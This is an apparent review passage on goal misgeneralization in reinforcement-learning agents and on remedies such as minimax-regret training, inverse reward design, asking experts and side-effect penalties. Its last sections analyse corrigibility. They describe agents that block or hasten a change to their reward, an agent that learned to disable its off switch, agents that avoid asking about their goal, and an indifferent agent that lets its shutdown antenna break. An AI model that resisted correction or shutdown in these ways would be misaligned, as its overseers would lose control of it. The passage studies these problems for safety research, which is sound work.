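The third game, keys and chests, rewards the agent for each chest it opens, and opening one uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues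 suggest that proxy goals are attractive when they are simpler than the intended objective or come up more often, as keys did compared with opened chests.

None of these games measured harm to others. The CoinRun agent stayed careful around enemies, but it had to survive to reach either the coin or the end of the level, so both goals required the same caution. An agent pursuing a proxy goal has no such reason to take precautions that only the intended objective requires. A vehicle that learned "go north" would still avoid crashes that delay it, but it might drive into the north bay after staff had closed it for repairs.

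Langosco and colleagues also compared two parts of the CoinRun agent. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the return and guides the actor's training. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, so an actor that maximised the critic's estimate would have stopped there. Instead, the agent passed through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

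The actor had therefore learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "get to the end wall". Even a critic with correct values might not have produced an actor that pursues the coin.

### Which goal an agent picks up

In a second maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training rewards did not favour colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the training algorithm.

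Chance can also determine which goal an agent learns. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that changing only the random seed in training could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The preference depended on which of the image's three colour channels the agent had learned to use to detect the goal, a choice that training left open.

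Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question on a larger scale by training 108 agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Most agents trained on one object and then on another, so their reward did change between the two stages. The researchers then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. Goals from the first stage still influenced agents after the second.

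Brown and Young explain the lasting influence with a simple model. Each colour and each shape has a value, and an object is worth the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its colour and shape until the object is worth a fixed amount. Suppose this amount is 4 and the agent learns all features equally fast. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the second stage rewards a black cross, "cross" already contributes 2, so training adds only 1 to "cross" and 1 to "black". The agent then values a red cross at 2 + 3 = 5 and a black cross at 3 + 1 = 4, so it prefers the old goal to the one it trained on last.

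The full model also accounts for agents learning some features faster than others, and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. It was fitted only to agents with one training stage, but it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to explain little of the overall variation. Each agent was also trained with only one random seed, which is a limitation because the seed can determine whether an agent prefers colour or shape.

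### Training on the worst case instead of the average

Placing the coin at random works if engineers already suspect that the agent is confusing the coin with the end of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that automatically search for situations that reveal such confusions.

A level is one version of the environment, and levels differ in whether they can expose a given proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended objective. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return on the intended objective. When the north bay is open, "go north" and "go to the sign" lead to the same route, so the level is non-distinguishing, but when the south bay is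 open, the routes differ and the level is distinguishing. The danger is greatest when the share of distinguishing levels is close to 0 in training (α) and close to 1 in deployment (β).

Ordinary training is meant to maximise the average return over the training levels, but in practice it only gets within some margin, ε, of the maximum. For returns between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 states that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within this margin pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended objective. A policy that pursues the proxy is within the margin because it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, which makes its average loss in training at most α.

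The alternative, minimax regret, is to make the worst-case regret as small as possible. An adversary picks the levels in which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return, and the agent trains on those. If the policy ignores the sign, the adversary will pick levels with the south bay open, however rare they were to begin with. By Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum falls at most ε short of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A policy that can tell which level it is in can act optimally in each one, so the minimum is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of levels.

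Suppose the south bay is open on 1% of training trips and 90% of deployment trips, and that a correct delivery scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives to the north bay | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Follows the sign, but 2% of deliveries fail in every level | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

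The vehicle that ignores the sign has the higher average return in training. With ε = 0.02, ordinary training could end with either policy, whereas minimax regret rules out the one that ignores the sign.

The guarantee weakens if the vehicle cannot see which bay is open. No training method can then produce a better policy than picking a bay at random, which has a regret of 0.5 in each level.

Maximising regret also keeps the adversary away from levels where no policy can succeed. If both bays are locked in a level, every policy scores 0 there, so the regret is 0. An adversary that looked for low returns instead would keep choosing that level, and the vehicle would learn nothing from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training this way, for the highest worst-case return, can permit goal misgeneralization.

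### Results in the mazes

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at 0% and 100%. Their ordinary method was domain randomization, which draws training levels from a fixed mix.

| Game | Intended objective | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training succeeded |
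|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well on levels that did not distinguish the two goals and pursued the proxy goal on levels that did. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not always enough.

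They compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training levels, while ordinary training needed 10%. When ACCEL was given the exact best return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

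A method that only replays levels cannot help if no distinguishing level appears. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization in that case, but only when its edits could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

When the methods did not have the exact best return for a level, they estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved on that level so far. This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent seldom earns a high return there by chance. The estimate of the best return is then too low, which makes the regret on the level seem small.

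*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states another guarantee: under certain conditions on the reward, the agent can solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Neither this guarantee nor Theorem 2 ensures that training will reach that point. In a real warehouse, nobody could calculate the best return for every situation, so the results with estimated regret are the more realistic guide.

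### If the reward is wrong in rare cases

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that designers may get such corner cases wrong. In their games the reward was correct by construction, so the experiments do not test this assumption. Two calculations show how much depends on it.

If the engineers wrote "north bay" in the reward where they meant "open bay", a vehicle that drives to the closed north bay earns the full reward. Its regret is 0, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting the level. Minimax regret therefore does not protect against a mistake in the agent's goal when the reward contains the same mistake.

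The second case is worse, because minimax regret makes a rare error more harmful. Suppose the reward is right except in one level in 10,000, where it gives 1 for parking on the walkway and 0 for a delivery. A vehicle that always delivers to the open bay loses only 0.0001 in average return, so ordinary training would barely change its behaviour. But its worst-case regret is 1. With ε = 0.02, minimax regret accepts only policies that park on the walkway at least 98% of the time in that level. Minimax regret gives full weight to rare errors in the reward as well as to the rare levels that expose a proxy goal, while training on average return neglects both.

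The adversary's choices could at least help engineers decide what to check. If they reviewed the reward in the levels with the highest regret before the agent trained on them, they would find the walkway error, but not the confusion between "north" and "open", because that confusion causes no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods treat the intended objective as uncertain in rare levels, which is also the idea behind inverse reward design and agents that ask for help.

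### Does a policy have a goal at all?

A sceptic could object that goals exist only in an observer's interpretation of an agent's behaviour. No part of the agent's network is labelled "goal", and many reward functions fit any finite record of behaviour. On this view, "the agent wants to go right" is a loose description, and "goal misgeneralization" is a dramatic name for an ordinary failure to generalize.

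Langosco and colleagues concede that other goals might explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for a tall wall that faces left. The actor and critic also disagreed, which makes it doubtful that the agent had one goal throughout.

But a description in terms of goals can make testable predictions. With the permeable wall, "go to the wall" and "move right" predicted different behaviour, and the agent's behaviour fitted only the second. Brown and Young tested such descriptions more systematically. For each agent, they gave every object a score, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. These agents had not needed to choose consistently between objects during training, because they had only seen one object at a time.

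Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was pursuing some goal from a list, or it was following a fixed rule without any goal. They tried the test in a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. For an agent that reliably went to the goal's old position, the path was millions of times more probable under the first explanation. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, the probability of the first explanation was about 7%. The test therefore distinguished a wrong goal from a loss of skill. However, it requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

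Sometimes engineers can read the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy on a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task of finding the goal, before anyone tested it with the goal and the lava elsewhere. Most agents are large neural networks, which are much harder to read.

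The theorems on minimax regret do not depend on the outcome of this debate. They compare the returns of policies that behave as if they pursued a proxy goal, and a vehicle that takes parcels to a closed bay has a low return whether or not it "wants" to go north. The objection is still a reason not to read too much into a word like "wants". Langosco and colleagues worry that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might stop its operators from switching it off, but these games do not test for that.

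### How low is a low reward?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as requiring a low reward in the new situation, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the definition never specifies how low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, which cannot distinguish harmful behaviour from behaviour that is merely less useful than it could be.

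Marklund and colleagues use two other reference points. The baseline value is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent, and anything below it is detrimental. The orthogonal value is the expected return if the world followed a very simple course unrelated to what people want. In their example of a city in the computer game Minecraft, this could mean filling every cell with a random block. This would destroy the city but still be far better than the worst case, a city made of the things its designer most detests.

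Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

Suppose a day in the warehouse is worth 100 without the vehicle, 150 with the best possible vehicle, and 0 if the stock is arranged in a way that helps nobody.

| What the vehicle does | Value of the day | Regret | Highest degree of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers most parcels to the open bay | 120 | 30 | None, since the vehicle is useful |
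| Stays parked out of everyone's way | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Takes parcels to the closed bay, and staff have to fetch them | 90 | 60 | 0.1 |
| Scatters the stock around the building | 20 | 130 | 0.8 |

The parked vehicle and the vehicle that goes to the closed bay have similar regret, but only the second is worse than having no vehicle. By the same standard, the CoinRun agent does no harm. It scores 10 points less than the best policy when it misses the coin, but the coin would also go uncollected if there were no agent.

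A limit on regret can still rule out harm if the best possible agent would improve the outcome by more than that limit. In this warehouse, any vehicle with a regret below 50 is better than none. If the best possible vehicle raised the day's return only from 100 to 101, a vehicle with a regret of 2 could be worse than none.

The definition is meaningful only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, and someone has to estimate what would have happened without the agent. It also averages over the designers' uncertainty. A vehicle with a 99% chance of a day worth 110 and a 1% chance of a day worth 0 has an expected value of 108.9, so it counts as beneficial. An injury to one worker would barely change the value on a scale that extends to the loss of everything in the building. Engineers who want to prevent such injuries still need a list of forbidden states or a limit on cost.

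## Agents that are unsure of their objective or expect it to change

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it pursued one goal without allowing for others. Designers can instead build agents that treat their objective as uncertain and become cautious, or ask for help, when the possible objectives require different actions. A separate problem is that an agent that expects its objective to change may have a reason to prevent the change.

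### A written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward function an engineer writes as evidence about the intended objective, not as its definition. This evidence covers only the situations the engineer had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. Her reward function favours short trips and avoids grass where possible, but she never thinks of lava. When the robot meets lava in deployment, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, the reward function turns that label into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive into the lava.

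None of Alice's tests contained lava, so a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in all of them. The robot should therefore allow for the possibility that she wants it to avoid lava, even though she never wrote that down.

To calculate how likely each possible objective is, suppose that the reward for a path is w · φ, a weighted sum of features as with successor features. Alice writes the weights w̃ but intends w*. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the training environment M̃:

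P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average total of each feature when the robot follows w̃ in training, and β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then gives the probability that Alice intends some particular weights w:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the probability of those weights before the robot sees Alice's reward. Z̃(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the rewards she could have written.

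In the earlier example, the vehicle chooses between a direct route through three cells of the packing area and a detour. Suppose it thinks its engineers are equally likely to intend a penalty of 2 for each packing-area cell or no penalty. They could have written a reward that leads to the direct route, but they wrote one that leads to the detour. If they intend the penalty, the detour is worth 36 and the direct route 34, so with β = 1 they would write the reward that leads to the detour with probability e³⁶ / (e³⁶ + e³⁴) ≈ 0.88. If they intend no penalty, the direct route is worth 40, and that probability is only about 0.02. The vehicle can therefore be 98% sure that they intend the penalty and so prefer the detour.

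Suppose somebody spills a liquid in an aisle. No training trip involved a spill, so the total for that feature was 0 whatever the engineers wrote. The formula therefore leaves every possible penalty for spills as probable as it was before.

In realistic problems, Z̃ is very hard to compute, because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimate it from a sample of rewards. They also tried a shortcut that treats the written reward as if Alice had supplied β demonstrations of good behaviour in training, and then applies inverse reinforcement learning.

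### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about the reward makes an agent careful only if it affects the agent's plans. Suppose the vehicle assigns a 98% probability to the spill being harmless and a 2% probability to it reducing the return by 100 points. Driving through returns either 40 or −60, which is 38 on average, while going round always returns 36, so a planner that maximises the average return drives through.

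Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible rewards according to their calculated probabilities and choose the path with the highest worst-case return across the sample. Driving through has a worst-case return of −60, so the vehicle goes round. This works only if the sample includes the harmful possibility, and a sample of 100 rewards would miss a possibility with a 2% probability about 13% of the time.

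*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example for an agent that learns from demonstrations. A tile of unknown reward lies on the shortest path to the goal, and the expert's demonstrations do not show whether crossing it is a good idea. Under the average reward, crossing is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the value of crossing drops to 2.7, and the agent goes round.

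A worst-case planner also needs a common reference point for the possible rewards. Suppose routes A and B return 10 and 8 under one possible reward, and 0 and 1 under another. The worst cases are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the planner picks B. If we add 100 to both returns under the second reward, B still has the higher return under that reward, but the worst cases become 10 for A and 8 for B, so the planner picks A. In the experiments of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, measuring every return relative to the average feature totals from training worked best.

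They tested the method on maps where lava covered 5% of the cells and counted how often the robot entered it. With simple indicators for each terrain, the cautious robot avoided the lava. When lava looked like the target to one of its sensors and like grass to the other, the robot coped by going to a target that both sensors recognised. The method still worked when the robot had no indicator for lava and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that knew only grass, dirt and target, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

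The main objection to this planner is that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold. In a warehouse, a vehicle using this planner might avoid a new lane that engineers had built to keep it away from people.

Caution reduces an agent's reward most when the agent still has much to learn about its objective. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined the method with questions to the designer. While the agent was unsure of the reward, its cautious planner took very safe routes and earned much less. The loss shrank abruptly once the agent was nearly certain of the intended behaviour, but by then an ordinary planner was also behaving optimally. Giving the agent better information is therefore more promising than making its planner bolder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise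 expect follow-up questions to be the key to correcting misspecified objectives.

### Asking an expert

Asking may also be the best option when no situation available before deployment can reveal a proxy goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied an agent that could ask for help in CoinRun. They trained this agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, where it could ask the expert to choose its action at any step. The agent asked whenever a measure of its uncertainty crossed a threshold, for instance when even its most probable action had an unusually low probability. It collected more coins with help than without for each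 of five such measures, even when it asked very rarely.

The agent usually asked too late, when it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across the coin. A policy can be certain about its next action while pursuing the wrong goal, so uncertainty about actions is a poor warning of goal misgeneralization. An anomaly detector for unusual observations did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the image. But an agent that asked at random moments did clearly better than the five uncertainty measures and about as well as the best detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because many came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

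To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask, which would be impossible in practice. Both did far better than any realistic method. The policy that saw the image asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other policy, which saw only the first agent's internal representation, asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation does not capture the coin. This fits what Langosco and colleagues found in the critic, although their agent's behaviour suggests that some information about the coin may remain.

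Asking takes up the expert's time. Trinh and colleagues left a penalty for this out of the reward because its appropriate size varies so much between applications, and compared methods at equal rates of asking. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty for each step the expert controls, equal to α times the expert's average reward per step, with α between 0 and 1. If an expert earns 40 points in a ten-step trip and α is 0.5, the penalty is 2 points per step, so handing over the whole trip leaves 20 points, or none if α is 1.

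Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three of them, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In ten environments, a neural network trained under test conditions did substantially better than the existing methods, which suggests that simple thresholds are too crude for deciding when to ask.

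The agents had no access to the expert before the test, so Danesh and colleagues could not directly tune how readily the agents asked it for help. Instead, they tuned this by having a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent ask the fully trained agent for help. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. The experts were all computer programs, so the tests do not show how well people would cope with frequent requests.

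Some theoretical work also studies agents that ask for help because trial and error is too dangerous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent learns about the payoffs of its actions only by asking a mentor, and the aim is for the share of steps at which it asks to fall towards zero over time. The agent can avoid catastrophe while asking this rarely only if answers carry over to similar states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes that an agent that reuses the mentor's answer for one state in another loses at most L times the distance between the two states. If L is 2 and the agent can tolerate a loss of 0.1, it can reuse an answer from any state within a distance of 0.05, and otherwise it has to ask.

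The CoinRun results show a practical weakness in this theory. An agent has to measure the distance between states using its own representation of them. If that representation leaves out the coin, two levels that differ only in the coin's position look the same to the agent, so it would treat the new level as familiar and not ask for help.

A language model could make advice easier to obtain. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo records of an agent's training in the maze game with the cheese. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the training levels did not separate the cheese from its location. The researchers then used its preferences between pairs of paths as a reward for the rest of the training. They varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear, and the method helped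 at seven of the sizes. It did not help when the region was so small that the two goals were indistinguishable in training, even though the model had correctly diagnosed the problem.

### Keeping future tasks possible

An agent that does not know its next objective can at least avoid making it impossible to achieve. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. They reward the agent for its ability to carry out possible future tasks from the state in which it leaves its surroundings. At the end of the present task, the extra reward is

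β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and β is a weight. Vᵢ(s) is γ raised to the number of steps the task would take from state s, or 0 if the task has become impossible. A smaller version of this reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, applies at every earlier step.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle can save two steps, worth 2 points, by taking a shortcut that knocks over a shelf. Two future tasks are equally likely. Each would take five steps, and only one needs the shelf. With γ = 0.9, the final extra reward is 0.59β if the shelf is standing and 0.30β if it is not. If this is the only extra reward counted, the vehicle avoids the shortcut when β is more than about 6.8.

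This reward can also encourage an agent to interfere with what other people are doing. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who eats it. No future task can involve the sushi once it is eaten, so the agent has a reason to take it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. In a predictable environment, the agent is then rewarded for each future task according to the lower of the two agents' values for that task. The person eats the sushi under the baseline policy, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

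The experiments tested four kinds of extra reward with an agent that learned by trial and error. One, reversibility, rewards the agent only for being able to return to the starting state. The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in a corner | Boxes stuck, two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
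| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Rewarding reversibility fails in the box environments because the task requires irreversible moves. The agent loses the reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The neural network version was less reliable, but only it could handle a larger puzzle with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory.

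Attainable utility preservation, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), is a closely related method. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the modified reward as

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

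where Qᵢ is the best achievable return under auxiliary reward i after an action, and a₀ is a baseline action such as waiting. Suppose the returns under two auxiliary rewards are 6 and 4 after waiting, and 6 and 1 after knocking over the shelf. The penalty for knocking it over is then λ × 3/10. An action that raised the 4 to 7 would have the same penalty, so the method discourages the agent from gaining abilities as well as from losing them.

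The auxiliary rewards can be random. An action that greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many random goals probably also affects its ability to pursue the right one. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random reward was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects in larger environments.

Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires the agent to compute the best return for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version accepts any numerical score in place of the returns and adjusts λ during use, much as algorithms for constrained MDPs adjust their multiplier. In their tests, the rate of violations came close to the target.

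### Which futures count

With these methods, designers don't have to list every hazard, but they still have to decide which future tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability and left a better choice to later work. If only one of 100 equally likely tasks needs the shelf, β has to be more than about 339, instead of 6.8, to protect it. Krakovna and colleagues choose the largest β that still lets the agent complete its present task, and in a large warehouse that value may be too small to protect the shelf.

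Both methods also measure what the agent itself can do, as *Be Considerate* (2021) and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observe. For example, a vehicle that has injured a worker can still reach every loading bay. The future-task method would penalise the injury only if the state recorded the worker's condition and enough of the future tasks required the worker to be unhurt.

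The choice of baseline can matter just as much. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. Attainable utility preservation usually compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with doing nothing since the start of the episode avoids this mistake, because the door would then have stayed shut.

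Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, add that penalties for deviating from a baseline may discourage good side effects as well as bad ones. They prefer to learn the penalty from feedback after deployment. Their agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only if the loss of expected reward stays within a limit set by the user, called the slack. If a vehicle's direct route has an expected reward of 40 and a cleaner route has 36, the vehicle can take the cleaner route with a slack of 4 but not with a slack of 3. Because the task comes before safety, Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, such as dirt on a rug.

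They also suggest changing the environment instead of the agent. For example, Amazon covered skylights to reduce glare for its warehouse robots. Similar changes can remove side effects that no policy could avoid.

### Why an agent might block a change of reward

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for ten steps. After five steps, its operators will switch it to a new reward, which calls for behaviour that earns nothing under the current one. The agent can block the switch but loses 2 points by doing so. Under its current reward, blocking is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points and accepting is worth 5. An agent that maximises its current reward will therefore block the switch, even if it has no goal of self-preservation.

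The result depends on how the agent values the steps after the switch. The computer scientist Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that plan around changes to their reward from agents that ignore such changes when they plan. The second kind may know about the switch but chooses its actions as if its present reward would last for all ten steps. A third kind of agent could count whatever reward is in force at each step.

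| How the agent values the last five steps | Blocking | Accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present reward, taking the switch into account | 8 | 5 | Blocks |
| By its present reward, ignoring the switch | 8 | 10 | Accepts |
| By the reward in force, if the new one pays 0.2 per step | 8 | 6 | Blocks |
| By the reward in force, if the new one pays 3 per step | 8 | 20 | Accepts |

The agent in the last row would earn even more if the switch came at the start, because ten steps at 3 points each are worth 30. It therefore has a reason to cause the switch, which could be as troublesome as resisting it.

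*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulated a planning agent that could create successors with altered rewards. The agent built cars and received more reward for a petrol car than for an electric one. It avoided creating a successor only if the change in rewards was large enough to affect which cars the successor would build. A smaller change to the reward for electric cars did not affect the best policy, so the agent had no reason to avoid it.

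An agent can resist without planning. A2C learned by trial and error to disable the off switch in the warehouse gridworld, and a frozen policy may repeat resistance it learned in training. Language models have also behaved in ways that preserve their existing aims.

An agent that is unsure of its objective may avoid finding out what that objective is, so uncertainty does not automatically solve this problem. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that gives equal weight to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which goal is right.

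An agent might give equal weight to two possible goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. If it doesn't ask which goal is correct, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it bakes one cake or causes three deaths, depending on the answer. A badly designed agent values these outcomes by its current equal weights, at 0.5 and 1.5, so asking is worth only 1 on average and it doesn't ask. A better-designed agent values each outcome by the goal that the answer would confirm, so asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and it asks.

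Even the better design fails if the agent can predict the answer. If it knows that the programmers will choose cake, asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying silent still seems worth 1.5. Armstrong's remedy is to require that, given any fact, none of the agent's actions can change the average weight it expects to give each goal later. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must then already value only cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

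### Compensating the agent

Utility indifference removes an agent's incentive to block a switch by compensating it for the utility it would lose. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of an AI system that a guard can blow up at the first sign of defection. A capable system might take control of the detonator first, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up as highly as not being blown up.

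The method leaves the utility of every outcome without the event unchanged. For outcomes in which the event happens, it replaces the utility u with

u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where U(E₁) is the expected utility if the event happens and U(E₀) the expected utility if it doesn't, given the same history up to that point. In the ten-step example, U(E₁) is 5 and U(E₀) is 10, so the compensation is 5. Accepting the switch is then worth 5 + 5 = 10 and blocking it is still worth 8, so the agent accepts. Armstrong proves that until the event occurs, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the probability of the event.

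Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, extend this to an agent that starts to maximise a new reward R′ after the switch. Just after the switch, the agent receives a one-off correction equal to

V*(R) − V(R′)

The correction is the best return the agent could still have earned under the old reward, minus the return it expects under the new one. Suppose five steps remain, in which the agent could have earned at most 5 under the old reward, and the new reward gives 3 per step. The correction is then 5 − 15 = −10, so the agent receives 15 − 10 = 5 in total over those steps, the same as if the old reward had continued. It therefore gains nothing by hastening the switch or preparing for it.

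An agent can cause harm by preparing for a later reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone with a wristband. At the door, it loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human check finds a mistake, but humans check only 1% of guests. At the bar, it gains a point for each guest with a wristband that it serves. If the robot maximises the sum of the two rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, including teenagers, which earns 0.99 points per guest compared with about 0.50 for judging honestly by appearance. With the correction, the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and it still serves everyone who has one.

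Designers have to calculate the compensation from the right starting point. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, which gives the agent the reward it would have expected to collect after reaching the button. Suppose the agent would have 3 points still to collect on a route past the button and 5 on a route that avoids it. Compensation of 3 makes the agent indifferent to a press once it is at the button, but it still prefers the route that avoids the button.

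The calculation can also fail if the agent works out in advance that the event is certain, because it then has to estimate the value of an impossible alternative. Armstrong therefore recommends making the event depend on something unpredictable, such as a quantum measurement.

### An indifferent agent and a broken switch

An agent that is indifferent to a switch has no reason to keep the switch working, so its operators can lose control of it even if it never tries to resist them. Suppose a vehicle receives the switch signal through an antenna. With the compensation, a future with the switch and a future without it are both worth 10 points. If the antenna comes loose, the vehicle will not give up even 0.1 points to fix it. If driving under a low shelf would save 1 point but tear the antenna off, the vehicle will drive under the shelf, because that future is worth 11 points instead of 10.

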